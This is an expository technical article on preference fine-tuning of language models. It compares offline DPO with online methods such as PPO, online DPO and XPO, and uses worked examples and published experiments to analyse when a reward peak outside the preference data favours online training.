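# Why online preference fine-tuning can outperform offline methods when the reward model peaks outside the preference data

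## Preference data, reward models and two ways to train on them

In preference fine-tuning, developers collect judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better, then train a language model to produce more of the preferred kind. This comes after pretraining, which yields a model that continues text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the effect of the stages after pretraining. A pretrained Llama model, given the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was", names George W. Bush and then continues with calendar entries and stray web text. Tülu 3, an open model that has been through the later stages, answers in two sentences.

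Developers can use the comparisons in two ways. *Offline training* fits the language model directly to a fixed set of them. *Online training* fits a separate scoring network, the reward model, to the comparisons, then samples new responses from the language model and adjusts it according to their scores. Researchers still dispute why online training should have any advantage when both methods can start from the same comparisons. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) connects the advantage to where the reward is highest. If the starting model rarely writes the best responses, sampling can gradually shift it towards them, while training on a fixed set may not.

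### Policies, comparisons and coverage

The literature calls the language model a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually straight after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training uses it to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

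*Preference data* are a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes one such set. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses gave 36 comparisons. The set had about 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are quite noisy.

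It matters which model writes the responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) samples both responses from the reference policy when possible, but notes that developers would often rather reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from other models. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two mismatches. The model that wrote the responses may differ from the reference policy at the start, and the policy being trained then moves away from the reference policy as training goes on.

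*Coverage* usually means how well the preference data represent the responses that a given policy would produce. Because coverage depends on the policy, the same dataset can cover the reference policy well and the trained policy badly. For example, comparisons between 80-word summaries cover a policy that writes 80-word summaries but barely cover one that writes 30-word summaries.

### Turning comparisons into a score

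To get from comparisons to a score, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call this simplified model of preferences unreasonable for data pooled from many raters, though they use it for most of their analysis. Pooled preferences can be circular, with A beating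 B, B beating C and C beating A, and a single score per response can't reproduce that.

Nobody observes the true reward. Developers estimate it with a network $r_\phi$, choosing its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. That means minimising, on average over the preference data,

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

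This is logistic regression on a difference of scores. The network is normally the supervised model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single score for the prompt and whole response instead of probabilities for the next token. The result is an *explicit reward model*, which Swamy and colleagues call "global" because it scores complete responses. It can score any text, including kinds of response that no labeller saw, but the loss constrains it only through the pairs in the data, so its scores for anything else are extrapolation.

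### The objective and its exact solution

Simply maximising the learned reward would push the policy wherever the reward model happens to score highly, errors included. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that are improbable under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the KL penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

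The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

The best policy, $\pi_r$, multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi = \pi_r$.

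An invented case with only three possible responses shows what the formula does.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 67% | 16% |
| B | 9% | 1 | 18% | 12% |
| C | 1% | 3 | 15% | 72% |

Response C is the *reward peak*, the response with the highest score. The reference policy generates it only one time in a hundred, but the optimal policy under the weaker penalty gives it most of the probability. Ten comparisons built from twenty reference-policy samples would leave out C about four times in five. The reward model's score for C would then be only an extrapolation, so the learned peak may differ from the true peak.

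The sum $Z(x)$ is easy to compute for three responses, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, it has roughly $10^{470}$ terms. Nobody can compute the optimal policy from the formula at that size. Offline and online training are two ways to avoid computing the sum.

### Offline training: DPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, and it works by running the exact solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

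$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the sum that nobody can compute cancels. What remains is a prediction about human preferences in terms of policy probabilities alone. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$ and fitting it to the labels gives the DPO loss:

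$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Set beside the reward-model loss, this is the same classification problem with one substitution. In place of the output of a scoring network stands

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which makes the policy an *implicit reward model*: it scores a response by how much more probable it has become than it was under the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues also study a version without the reference policy, in which the score is just the sum of the token log-probabilities, and call it "local". Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit form can represent every reward function that the Bradley-Terry model can tell apart. On paper, then, the substitution costs nothing in what the model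 can express.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, and training widens that gap. The preferred response need not become more probable. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, with the rejected response's falling more. Training steps are larger for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, as in Guo and colleagues' work, a predicted preference of 73% requires the probability ratio of the preferred response to exceed that of the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000, or about 22% per token over a 50-token response. Training uses only the fixed pairs, and the policy generates no text during it.

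### Online training: PPO and online DPO

Online training keeps the explicit reward model and approaches the optimal policy by trial and error. Because text consists of discrete tokens, gradients cannot pass from the reward model's score back through the sampled words to the policy's parameters. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, and the usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO).

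An InstructGPT-style training round starts with prompts that have no human labels. OpenAI used 31,000 of them. The policy writes a response to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, predicts the score, and training makes responses more probable if they score above the prediction and less probable if they score below it. Several updates can reuse the same sample, so the policy may change too much. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) addresses this by dividing each action's new probability (for a language model, each token's) by its probability when the sample was drawn, and clipping the ratio to a narrow range around 1. An update gains nothing by moving the ratio further beyond that range. The next round samples from the updated policy.

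Online DPO uses the DPO loss in place of the reinforcement-learning step and differs from offline DPO only in where the preference pairs come from. Swamy and colleagues sample 25 responses per prompt from the current policy, rank them with a reward model, and use the highest-ranked response as the preferred one and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one. They train the reward model on the same comparisons and from the same supervised checkpoint as offline DPO, so their online and offline runs differ only in the training pairs.

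The original online DPO of Guo and colleagues shares the name but is a different experiment. At every step, it samples two new responses from the policy being trained, PaLM 2-XS, and uses a much larger language model, PaLM 2-L, to choose between them. Human raters clearly preferred the results to those of offline DPO. But the larger model's judgements add information that the fixed comparisons do not contain, so the result cannot show that online training extracts more from the same data.

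The case that needs explaining involves no new human judgements. The policy generates new responses, but they are scored by a reward model whose only information about human preferences comes from the original comparisons. Tajwar and colleagues therefore class such methods as offline model-based reinforcement learning, in which the policy is trained against a learned model of the environment, without further access to the environment itself. Guo and colleagues add that the mismatch between data and policy moves to the reward model, which was trained on one policy's responses and must now score another's. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons between rounds, as OpenAI did to a limited extent for InstructGPT, but these add new information, so an improvement from them would be unsurprising.

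### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Current systems combine several kinds of training. The Tülu 3 recipe of late 2024, which Lambert treats as a reference point, uses supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then a small reinforcement-learning run on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1 was trained mainly by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with preference reward models used near the end for general requests. The recipes for several 2026 models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3, train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one, using text that the final model itself generates. The question of how well a learned reward extrapolates still applies to tasks that can only be scored by a judgement of preference, but not to those where a program checks the answer.

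*Large Language Model Post-Training*, an April 2026 survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes *off-policy* methods, which learn from text supplied from outside, from *on-policy* methods, which learn from the model's own samples. Offline DPO is off-policy in this sense, and many developers still use it. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with it because it is simple and performs well. The responses it trains on can come from entirely different models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, the developers took the preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

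Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as PPO in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Most later studies have favoured online methods, though Lambert considers the margin small. Swamy and colleagues still find a gap that needs explaining, even when the preference comparisons, starting checkpoint and optimiser are all the same.

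## How a reward peak outside the data can favour online training

Offline and online DPO can start from the same comparisons and the same checkpoint, so any difference between them has to come from how they treat responses that nobody compared. According to the reward-peak argument, online training does better there:

1. The learned reward is highest on responses that the preference data do not contain.
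2. The policy writes such responses, or responses part of the way towards them, often enough for the reward model to score them and for training to make them more common.
3. Offline training on the same comparisons raises their probability less, because no pair in the data contains them.
4. The learned scores for these responses are roughly right, so a higher learned reward really does mean a better response.

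If all four hold, online training produces a better policy from the same human judgements.

The first three steps establish only that online training obtains a higher *learned* reward. The version of the argument that Swamy and colleagues examine stops there, and they add that it relies on an unstated assumption that reward models generalise better than policies do. Step 4 requires the reward model to extrapolate well, while step 3 requires the policy to extrapolate less well, or at least differently. Step 3 needs scrutiny because a language model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update on one pair also changes the probability of responses outside the pair. Offline training can therefore affect a response even if it is missing from the data.

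### Three meanings of "outside"

Discussions of the argument often run together three situations, which differ in what the peak is outside of.

The reward peak may lie where the reference policy rarely samples. Tajwar and colleagues base their argument mainly on this case. They measure how far training has to move the policy by the divergence between the reference policy and the distribution proportional to $\exp(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. In their experiments, fresh samples helped most when this divergence was large.

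Swamy and colleagues restate the argument for the case where the peak instead lies outside the preference data. A response that is rare under the reference policy can still be in the data if another model wrote the data, as happened with Olmo 3. The data can also lack responses that the policy often writes, such as short answers when the dataset compares only long ones.

The reward model may peak at responses that people would not rate highest, and a policy that learns to produce them may get worse.

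The first two situations are easy to confuse because, when developers sample both responses in every pair from the reference policy, a peak that is rare under that policy is usually missing from the data too. Tajwar and colleagues treat data coverage as a separate condition, but they measure it by how probable the dataset's responses are, on average, under the reference policy. A dataset can score very well on that measure and still miss the peak.

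### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and one feature, such as how specific the advice is, takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 5 respectively. The preference data compare A with B and B with C many times each, but never include D. In both comparisons, the response with the higher value wins 73% of the time.

A linear reward model, $r = w \times \text{feature}$, has one parameter to fit. Under the Bradley-Terry model a 73% win rate means a reward gap of 1. Both pairs differ by 1 in the feature, so $w = 1$ and the learned reward equals the feature. D gets the highest score, 5, purely by extrapolation. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective then gives these policies:

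| Response | Feature and learned reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C | 3 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| D | 5 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

At β = 0.5, for example, D's weight before normalisation is $0.01 \times e^{10} \approx 220$, while C's is $0.19 \times e^{6} \approx 77$.

The peak at D, with its score of 5, comes from assuming that the trend continues in a straight line. A reward model whose score rises from 1 to 3 and then levels off fits the comparisons equally well, but it gives D a score of 3. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy then writes D 4% of the time instead of 69%.

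Suppose instead that the DPO policy is trained offline and has a separate adjustable probability for each response. At β = 0.5, the best fit to the A–B comparisons makes B about 4.4 times as probable as A, and the best fit to the B–C comparisons makes C about 4.7 times as probable as B. D does not appear in the loss, so its probability could be 1% or 99% without changing the loss, as long as the other three divide the remainder in the same proportions.

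The result changes if the policy depends on the feature as well:

$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(\theta \cdot \text{feature}(y)/\beta\big).$$

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study policies of this form with many features instead of one. They note that this form covers a language model in which training changes only the last layer. With one feature, the policy's implicit reward is $\theta$ times the feature, plus a constant that cancels within each pair. The DPO loss is therefore the same as the reward model's loss, and minimising it gives $\theta = 1$, which gives the policy in the table. Offline training has raised D's probability from 1% to 69% without sampling D or using any comparison that includes it.

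The same two choices are open for the reward model, which could also have a separate adjustable score for each response. At β = 0.5, the four cases are:

| | Separate value for each response | Values tied to the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then exact optimisation | D's score, and so its probability, undetermined | D at 69% |
| Offline DPO | D's probability undetermined | D at 69% |

So online training has an advantage in this example only if the reward model's scores follow the feature and the policy's probabilities do not. If the reverse were true, offline training would find D instead. When the reward model and the policy have the same form, the two methods agree, and Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this under idealised assumptions. The advantage therefore depends on how each network generalises, which the position of the peak doesn't determine.

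The example also helps to separate the first two meanings of "outside". Suppose the data also included comparisons between C and D, with D winning 88% of the time, as its reward gap of 2 implies. The policy with separate probabilities would then learn D's proper share as well, and offline DPO would arrive at the same 69%. D would be as rare under the reference policy as before, but the exact solutions would no longer differ. Rarity on its own can only affect how quickly or reliably training reaches the solution. Tajwar and colleagues accept this, saying that the methods would all find the same policy given full coverage and unlimited computation. Their explanation concerns limited training. When data is missing, more training on the same pairs would not supply the missing ratio.

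If D is instead absent from the data but the reference policy generates it 30% of the time, online sampling finds D within a few draws. Offline DPO with a separate probability for each response still gets no information about D from the data.

### When the peak is false

So far D's true reward has not mattered, because neither method has access to it. Suppose it is either 5, as the reward model predicts, or 0, perhaps because very specific advice is usually invented. In both cases, the true rewards of A, B and C equal their learned rewards.

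| Policy | Probability of D | Mean true reward if D is worth 5 | Mean true reward if D is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 17% | 2.78 | 1.94 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 69% | 4.31 | 0.84 |
| A, B and C in their β = 0.5 proportions, D left alone | 1% | 2.78 | 2.73 |

With the weaker penalty, pursuing the peak more than doubles the mean true reward if the peak is real and halves it if the peak is false. The learned reward averages 4.31 in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from that number alone whether the peak is real. With the stronger penalty, the policy beats the reference even when the peak is false, because it gains more from preferring C to A than it loses on D.

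The last row describes a policy that learns everything the comparisons support and leaves D at its original 1%. This policy gives up most of the possible gain, but it is safe. If D is worth either 5 or 0, pursuing the peak at β = 0.5 beats it on average only when the chance of 5 is above about 55%. The case for online training from an unseen peak therefore depends partly on whether the reward model is right about that peak. A failure to extrapolate can even protect an offline policy, although DPO doesn't guarantee that D stays at 1%, because its loss doesn't depend on D's probability.

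### How far sampling can reach

The optimum at β = 0.5 gives D most of the probability, but online training has to sample D before it can reinforce it. The chance that $n$ independent draws include a response of probability $p$ is $1-(1-p)^n$. Swamy and colleagues draw 25 responses per prompt. D's reference probability is 0.01, so 25 draws would include it 22% of the time. If its probability were one in a million, they would include it for about one prompt in 40,000.

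Even when D turns up, the initial push is weak. Suppose the policy has a separate logit (a score that softmax converts into a probability) for each response. A policy-gradient method such as PPO then moves each logit, on average, in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. The average starts at 1.72, so the first push on D is $0.01 \times 3.28 \approx 0.03$, and the push on C is $0.19 \times 1.28 \approx 0.24$. Training therefore favours C about seven times as strongly as D, although D scores higher. D's turn comes later. Once A, B and C reach their optimal proportions, their rewards minus the KL penalty are equal, and D alone stands above the average. Training then goes on moving probability to D until it reaches 69%.

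Foster and colleagues describe the difficulty with a *coverage coefficient*, the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference policy:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Informally, this is how many responses one must draw from the reference policy to get a high-reward one by chance. In the four-response example, it is about 17 at β = 1 and 69 at β = 0.5.

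The coefficient depends on β, which matters for very rare peaks. If D's reference probability falls to one in a million and β stays at 0.5, the optimal policy produces D only 0.02% of the time, so a search that misses it loses almost nothing. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces D more than 99.9% of the time, but 25 draws from the reference policy still almost never include it. Missing the peak therefore matters much only when the penalty is weak enough for the optimal policy to produce D often.

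Sampling can, however, reach the peak over several rounds of training. Suppose a reward model gives higher rewards to shorter summaries, and the reference policy writes summaries with an average length of 80 words and a standard deviation of 15. Only about one in 2,300 has 30 words or fewer, but the shortest of 25 samples has about 50 words on average. If training moves the policy's average to 50 words and the spread stays the same, about one summary in 11 has 30 words or fewer. After two or three rounds, the policy produces summaries of lengths that it would hardly ever have sampled at the start.

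Tajwar and colleagues illustrate this gradual movement, which relies on two conditions that the four-response example lacks. First, the reward must rise along the way, so that a 50-word summary already scores better than an 80-word one. Second, making 50-word summaries more common must also make 30-word summaries more common, so the policy must generalise from one length to the next. A policy with a separate probability for each response could not do this. The stepping-stone account therefore requires a policy that generalises well enough to reach the next length from its own samples, but not well enough to have reached the reward peak from the offline pairs.

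### Weak signals from nearly equal scores

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor guide for this search. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this using *reward variance*, the variance of the learned reward over responses sampled from the current policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent samples. If all the samples score nearly the same, $r(y) - \bar r$ is close to zero for each one, and the policy-gradient update almost disappears.

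The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. The proof rules out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration by showing that when the variance is low, both the gradient and the higher derivatives of the objective are small.

If D again has a probability of one in a million, but A, B and C now score 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, the reward model still ranks all four responses correctly and still peaks at D. However, the reward variance drops from about 0.6 to less than 0.0001, and the lower bound on training time grows about twentyfold. D's score of 5 hardly helps because the policy almost never writes D. In a more extreme construction by Razin and colleagues, the reward model gives one excellent response a high score and every other response the same low score. This reward model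 works well for policies that sometimes write the excellent response, but training can be arbitrarily slow for policies that almost never do. In the favourable case, their guarantee on the training time is of the order of one divided by the initial probability of the excellent response.

They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a strong public reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the initial policy and from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. The reward model trained only on the policy's own responses had twice the reward variance of the one trained only on UltraFeedback (0.63 against 0.31). A further reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed its scores together, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11. It raised the true reward more slowly than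 less accurate reward models did. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the learned reward and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. The exact correlations mean little with so few reward models, but accuracy does not easily explain the slow progress of the perfectly accurate one. High variance does not guarantee a good outcome either. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in learned reward, but the true reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

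The reward-peak argument therefore depends on the slope of the learned reward around the current policy as well as the location of its maximum. The slope doesn't explain every online result. Swamy and colleagues point out that reward variance cannot explain the gap in their own experiments, because their online DPO uses the reward model only to pick the best and worst of the 25 samples. Scores that differ by 0.01 give the same label as scores that differ by 4. Their method is still limited by what the 25 samples contain.

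### Exploration bonuses

PPO and online DPO explore passively: they sample from the current policy and do not deliberately seek out unusual responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail badly even when a labeller judges new samples in every round. In their construction, a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy rarely writes the better one. With a probability that does not shrink as β does, every policy that online DPO produces stays well short of the optimum for at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Offline DPO also fails in this construction. This is a worst case, with no intermediate responses to help the policy move from one response to the other, but it shows that both online and offline training can fail when the reward peaks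 far from the reference policy.

Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round it samples one response from the current policy and one, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy, obtains a preference label for the pair, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

over all the pairs so far, with the DPO loss taken as a sum. The added term rewards the policy for making typical reference responses less probable, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The probability has to go somewhere, and the comparisons decide where it can go without raising the DPO loss.

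Suppose the policy in the four-response example has separate probabilities for the responses, and no reference sample so far has been D. The comparisons fix only the proportions among A, B and C, so the policy can lower all three together without raising the DPO loss, and the bonus shifts almost all the probability to D. In the next round the policy generates D, and a labeller compares it with a typical reference response. If D is good, the policy has found the peak; otherwise, training on the new label makes D less likely. Reinforcement-learning theorists call this *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of samples XPO needs does not grow exponentially as β shrinks, even when the reference policy covers the best responses poorly.

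The second half of that argument holds only if the label adds new information. If the label comes from a frozen reward model fitted to the original comparisons, sampling D only returns the score of 5 that the model already extrapolated for it. Exploration can then help the policy reach the learned peak sooner, but it cannot show that the peak is false.

The experimental support for XPO is preliminary. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a separate preference model to supply the labels. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two automated tests of chat quality, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. Xie and colleagues warn that scores can differ by 3 or 4 points between training runs with different random seeds, which is more than either gain.

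Later theory also limits what such bonuses can do. Foster and colleagues use a framework that counts rewards and samples separately. In it, an algorithm must draw at least about $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples, or a number exponential in 1/β if that is smaller, unless it obtains rewards for a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. The proof uses a problem with a single good response that the reference policy rarely writes, so an algorithm must either try an enormous number of parameter settings or keep sampling until the response appears. A bonus like XPO's can reduce the number of labels, but they show that methods that only modify training in this way cannot both save labels and run efficiently, even when coverage is good.

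Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the reference policy but requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those of pairs it already has. The number of labels therefore stays small however many responses it draws. This helps most when people supply the labels. With a frozen reward model, scoring a response takes only one pass through a network, and drawing the samples still takes most of the computation. These results hold for policies of the simple feature-based form, and Foster and colleagues show one way to soften the limit. If an algorithm can explore token by token, and a token-by-token model can represent the optimal policy, a token-level coefficient replaces the one for whole responses and can be far smaller. For example, if the optimal policy makes each token of a 50-token response twice as probable, the ratio for each token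 is 2, while the ratio for the whole response is about $10^{15}$.

Two papers from late 2025 continue both lines of work. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that existing bonuses can fail to be optimistic, and gives a formal condition under which a bonus does push the policy towards responses it has rarely tried. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses a model's internal representations to choose which samples to try, and reports that this makes better use of a verifier than random sampling does. It also asks whether deliberate exploration can do more than sharpening, which means raising the probability of responses the base model could already produce.

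## Experiments that vary where the reward peaks

Tajwar and colleagues ran the experiments behind the claim that online training helps most when the reward peaks on responses the starting model rarely produces. They built tasks where they could choose the peak's location, then varied how old the policy's samples were when it trained on them. Later studies used larger models and real preference datasets, but they varied the training data and not the location of the peak.

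### A task with a known reward

In the smallest task, the prompt is a single token and the response is ten tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100. Every token earns a reward that depends on its number, and the response earns the average. The reference policy favours tokens around number 15. Under one reward function, the best token is number 70:

$$R_1(a) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a-70}{10}\right)^2\right).$$

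The other function, $R_2$, has the same shape but peaks at token 20, close to what the reference policy already produces. In the distribution that Tajwar and colleagues used to build the reference policy, token 70 is about eight times rarer than token 20. If the ten positions are independent, a response made entirely of 70s is about a billion times rarer than one made entirely of 20s.

The policy, a transformer with 0.9 million parameters, wrote ten responses to a prompt and trained on the best one. Tajwar and colleagues fixed the total number of samples and varied how many the policy generated before each round of updates. With large batches, the later updates in a round used stale samples, written by an earlier version of the policy. Fresh samples gave better results under both reward functions, but stale samples worsened results much more when the peak was at token 70.

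The appendix also compares online and offline training using IPO. This method is related to DPO, but it pushes the gap between the two log-probabilities towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. When the reward peaked at token 70, offline IPO reached an average reward of 0.82 and online IPO reached 0.92, out of a maximum of 1.

This comparison favors online training more than the case that needs explaining does. The reward is known exactly, so each fresh sample provides correct information about a response that the offline data may lack. A frozen reward model could only extrapolate to such a response. The averaging also rewards partial progress. A response with a single token at 70 earns about a tenth of the maximum, and at least a third of the reference policy's responses contain some token between 60 and 80. The policy can therefore approach the peak one token at a time,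 without having to sample the billion-to-one response by chance.

### Length tasks with a learned reward

For the next set of tasks, Tajwar and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and trained a reward model on preference pairs. The true reward depended only on response length, so they could track it throughout training while the policy optimised the learned reward.

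- In *Min Length*, shorter is always better, so the true peak is at a length of zero. The pairs resemble what the reference policy writes, which is much longer.
- In *Mode Length*, the best length is 203, the average in the dataset. The reference policy writes such responses all the time.
- *Skew Length* has the same true reward as Min Length, but the researchers cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to short lengths drawn from an exponential distribution. The other 5% come from the ordinary supervised model.

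The experiments used PPO, with 64 responses for each update and between 64 and 256 sampled at a time. A batch of 64 is used up in one update, while a batch of 256 lasts for four, so its last update uses responses from a policy three updates old. In Min Length, fresher samples led to shorter responses. They also helped in Skew Length, where the differences in learned reward between fresh and stale runs were larger. In Mode Length, the age of the samples hardly mattered. The online methods REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient algorithm) and reward-weighted regression (which imitates the policy's own samples in proportion to their exponentiated rewards) showed the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs.

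Reusing old samples did less harm in moderation. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because of its clipping. Without clipping, training on the best of several samples improved with two passes but got worse with many.

So a distant peak does make fresh samples more valuable, even when a learned model supplies the scores. But every run in these comparisons is online. The "stale" runs still train on the policy's own recent responses, scored by the reward model, and none of them is restricted to the original pairs. For the contrast with offline DPO one has to turn again to the appendix, which reports where each method ended up:

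| Method | Known reward, peak at token 70 (higher is better) | Min Length (lower is better) | Skew Length (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO or DPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Online IPO or DPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |

In Min Length, offline DPO reached the peak and finished well ahead of PPO. Online DPO also reached the peak, in 0.4 hours compared with 1.3 for offline DPO, so sampling saved time without improving the result. In Skew Length, online DPO finished closer to the peak than offline DPO, but the difference is smaller than the reported spread for offline DPO (14.0).

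The Min Length result doesn't fit the reward-peak argument well. Of the three length tasks, it comes closest to having a reward peak outside the data, because the pairs come from a model that rarely writes near-empty responses. Yet a policy trained only on those pairs learned to write them. Length may be too easy a test, because a policy can extend the trend "shorter is better" as readily as a reward model can, much like the policy in the four-response example whose probabilities followed the feature. A subtler quality might behave differently, but the length tasks don't test that.

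In Skew Length, by contrast, the short responses are rare under the reference policy but common in the preference data, so the data cover the peak. This leaves only the speed and reliability of training to explain. No task tests the remaining combination, in which the reference policy often writes the best responses but the dataset lacks them, although this would have most cleanly separated the effect of missing data from that of a distant peak. Tajwar and colleagues also say they did not study the effect of reward-model quality, so we can't tell from the experiments how well the reward model has to extrapolate.

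The researchers also tested whether fresher samples help on a more realistic task, AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences over answers to general instructions. A separate "gold" reward model labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and later judged the results. Fresher samples gave higher gold rewards with both REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression. However, this experiment did not vary where the reward peaks. The researchers infer that the peak lies away from the reference policy because earlier evidence suggests that preference labels favour longer responses.

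### Pushing down bad responses

Besides where their samples come from, online and offline methods often differ in whether the loss only makes good responses more probable or also makes bad ones less probable. Tajwar and colleagues call the downward push on bad responses a *negative gradient*. DPO and PPO both have one, but supervised training on the preferred responses alone does not.

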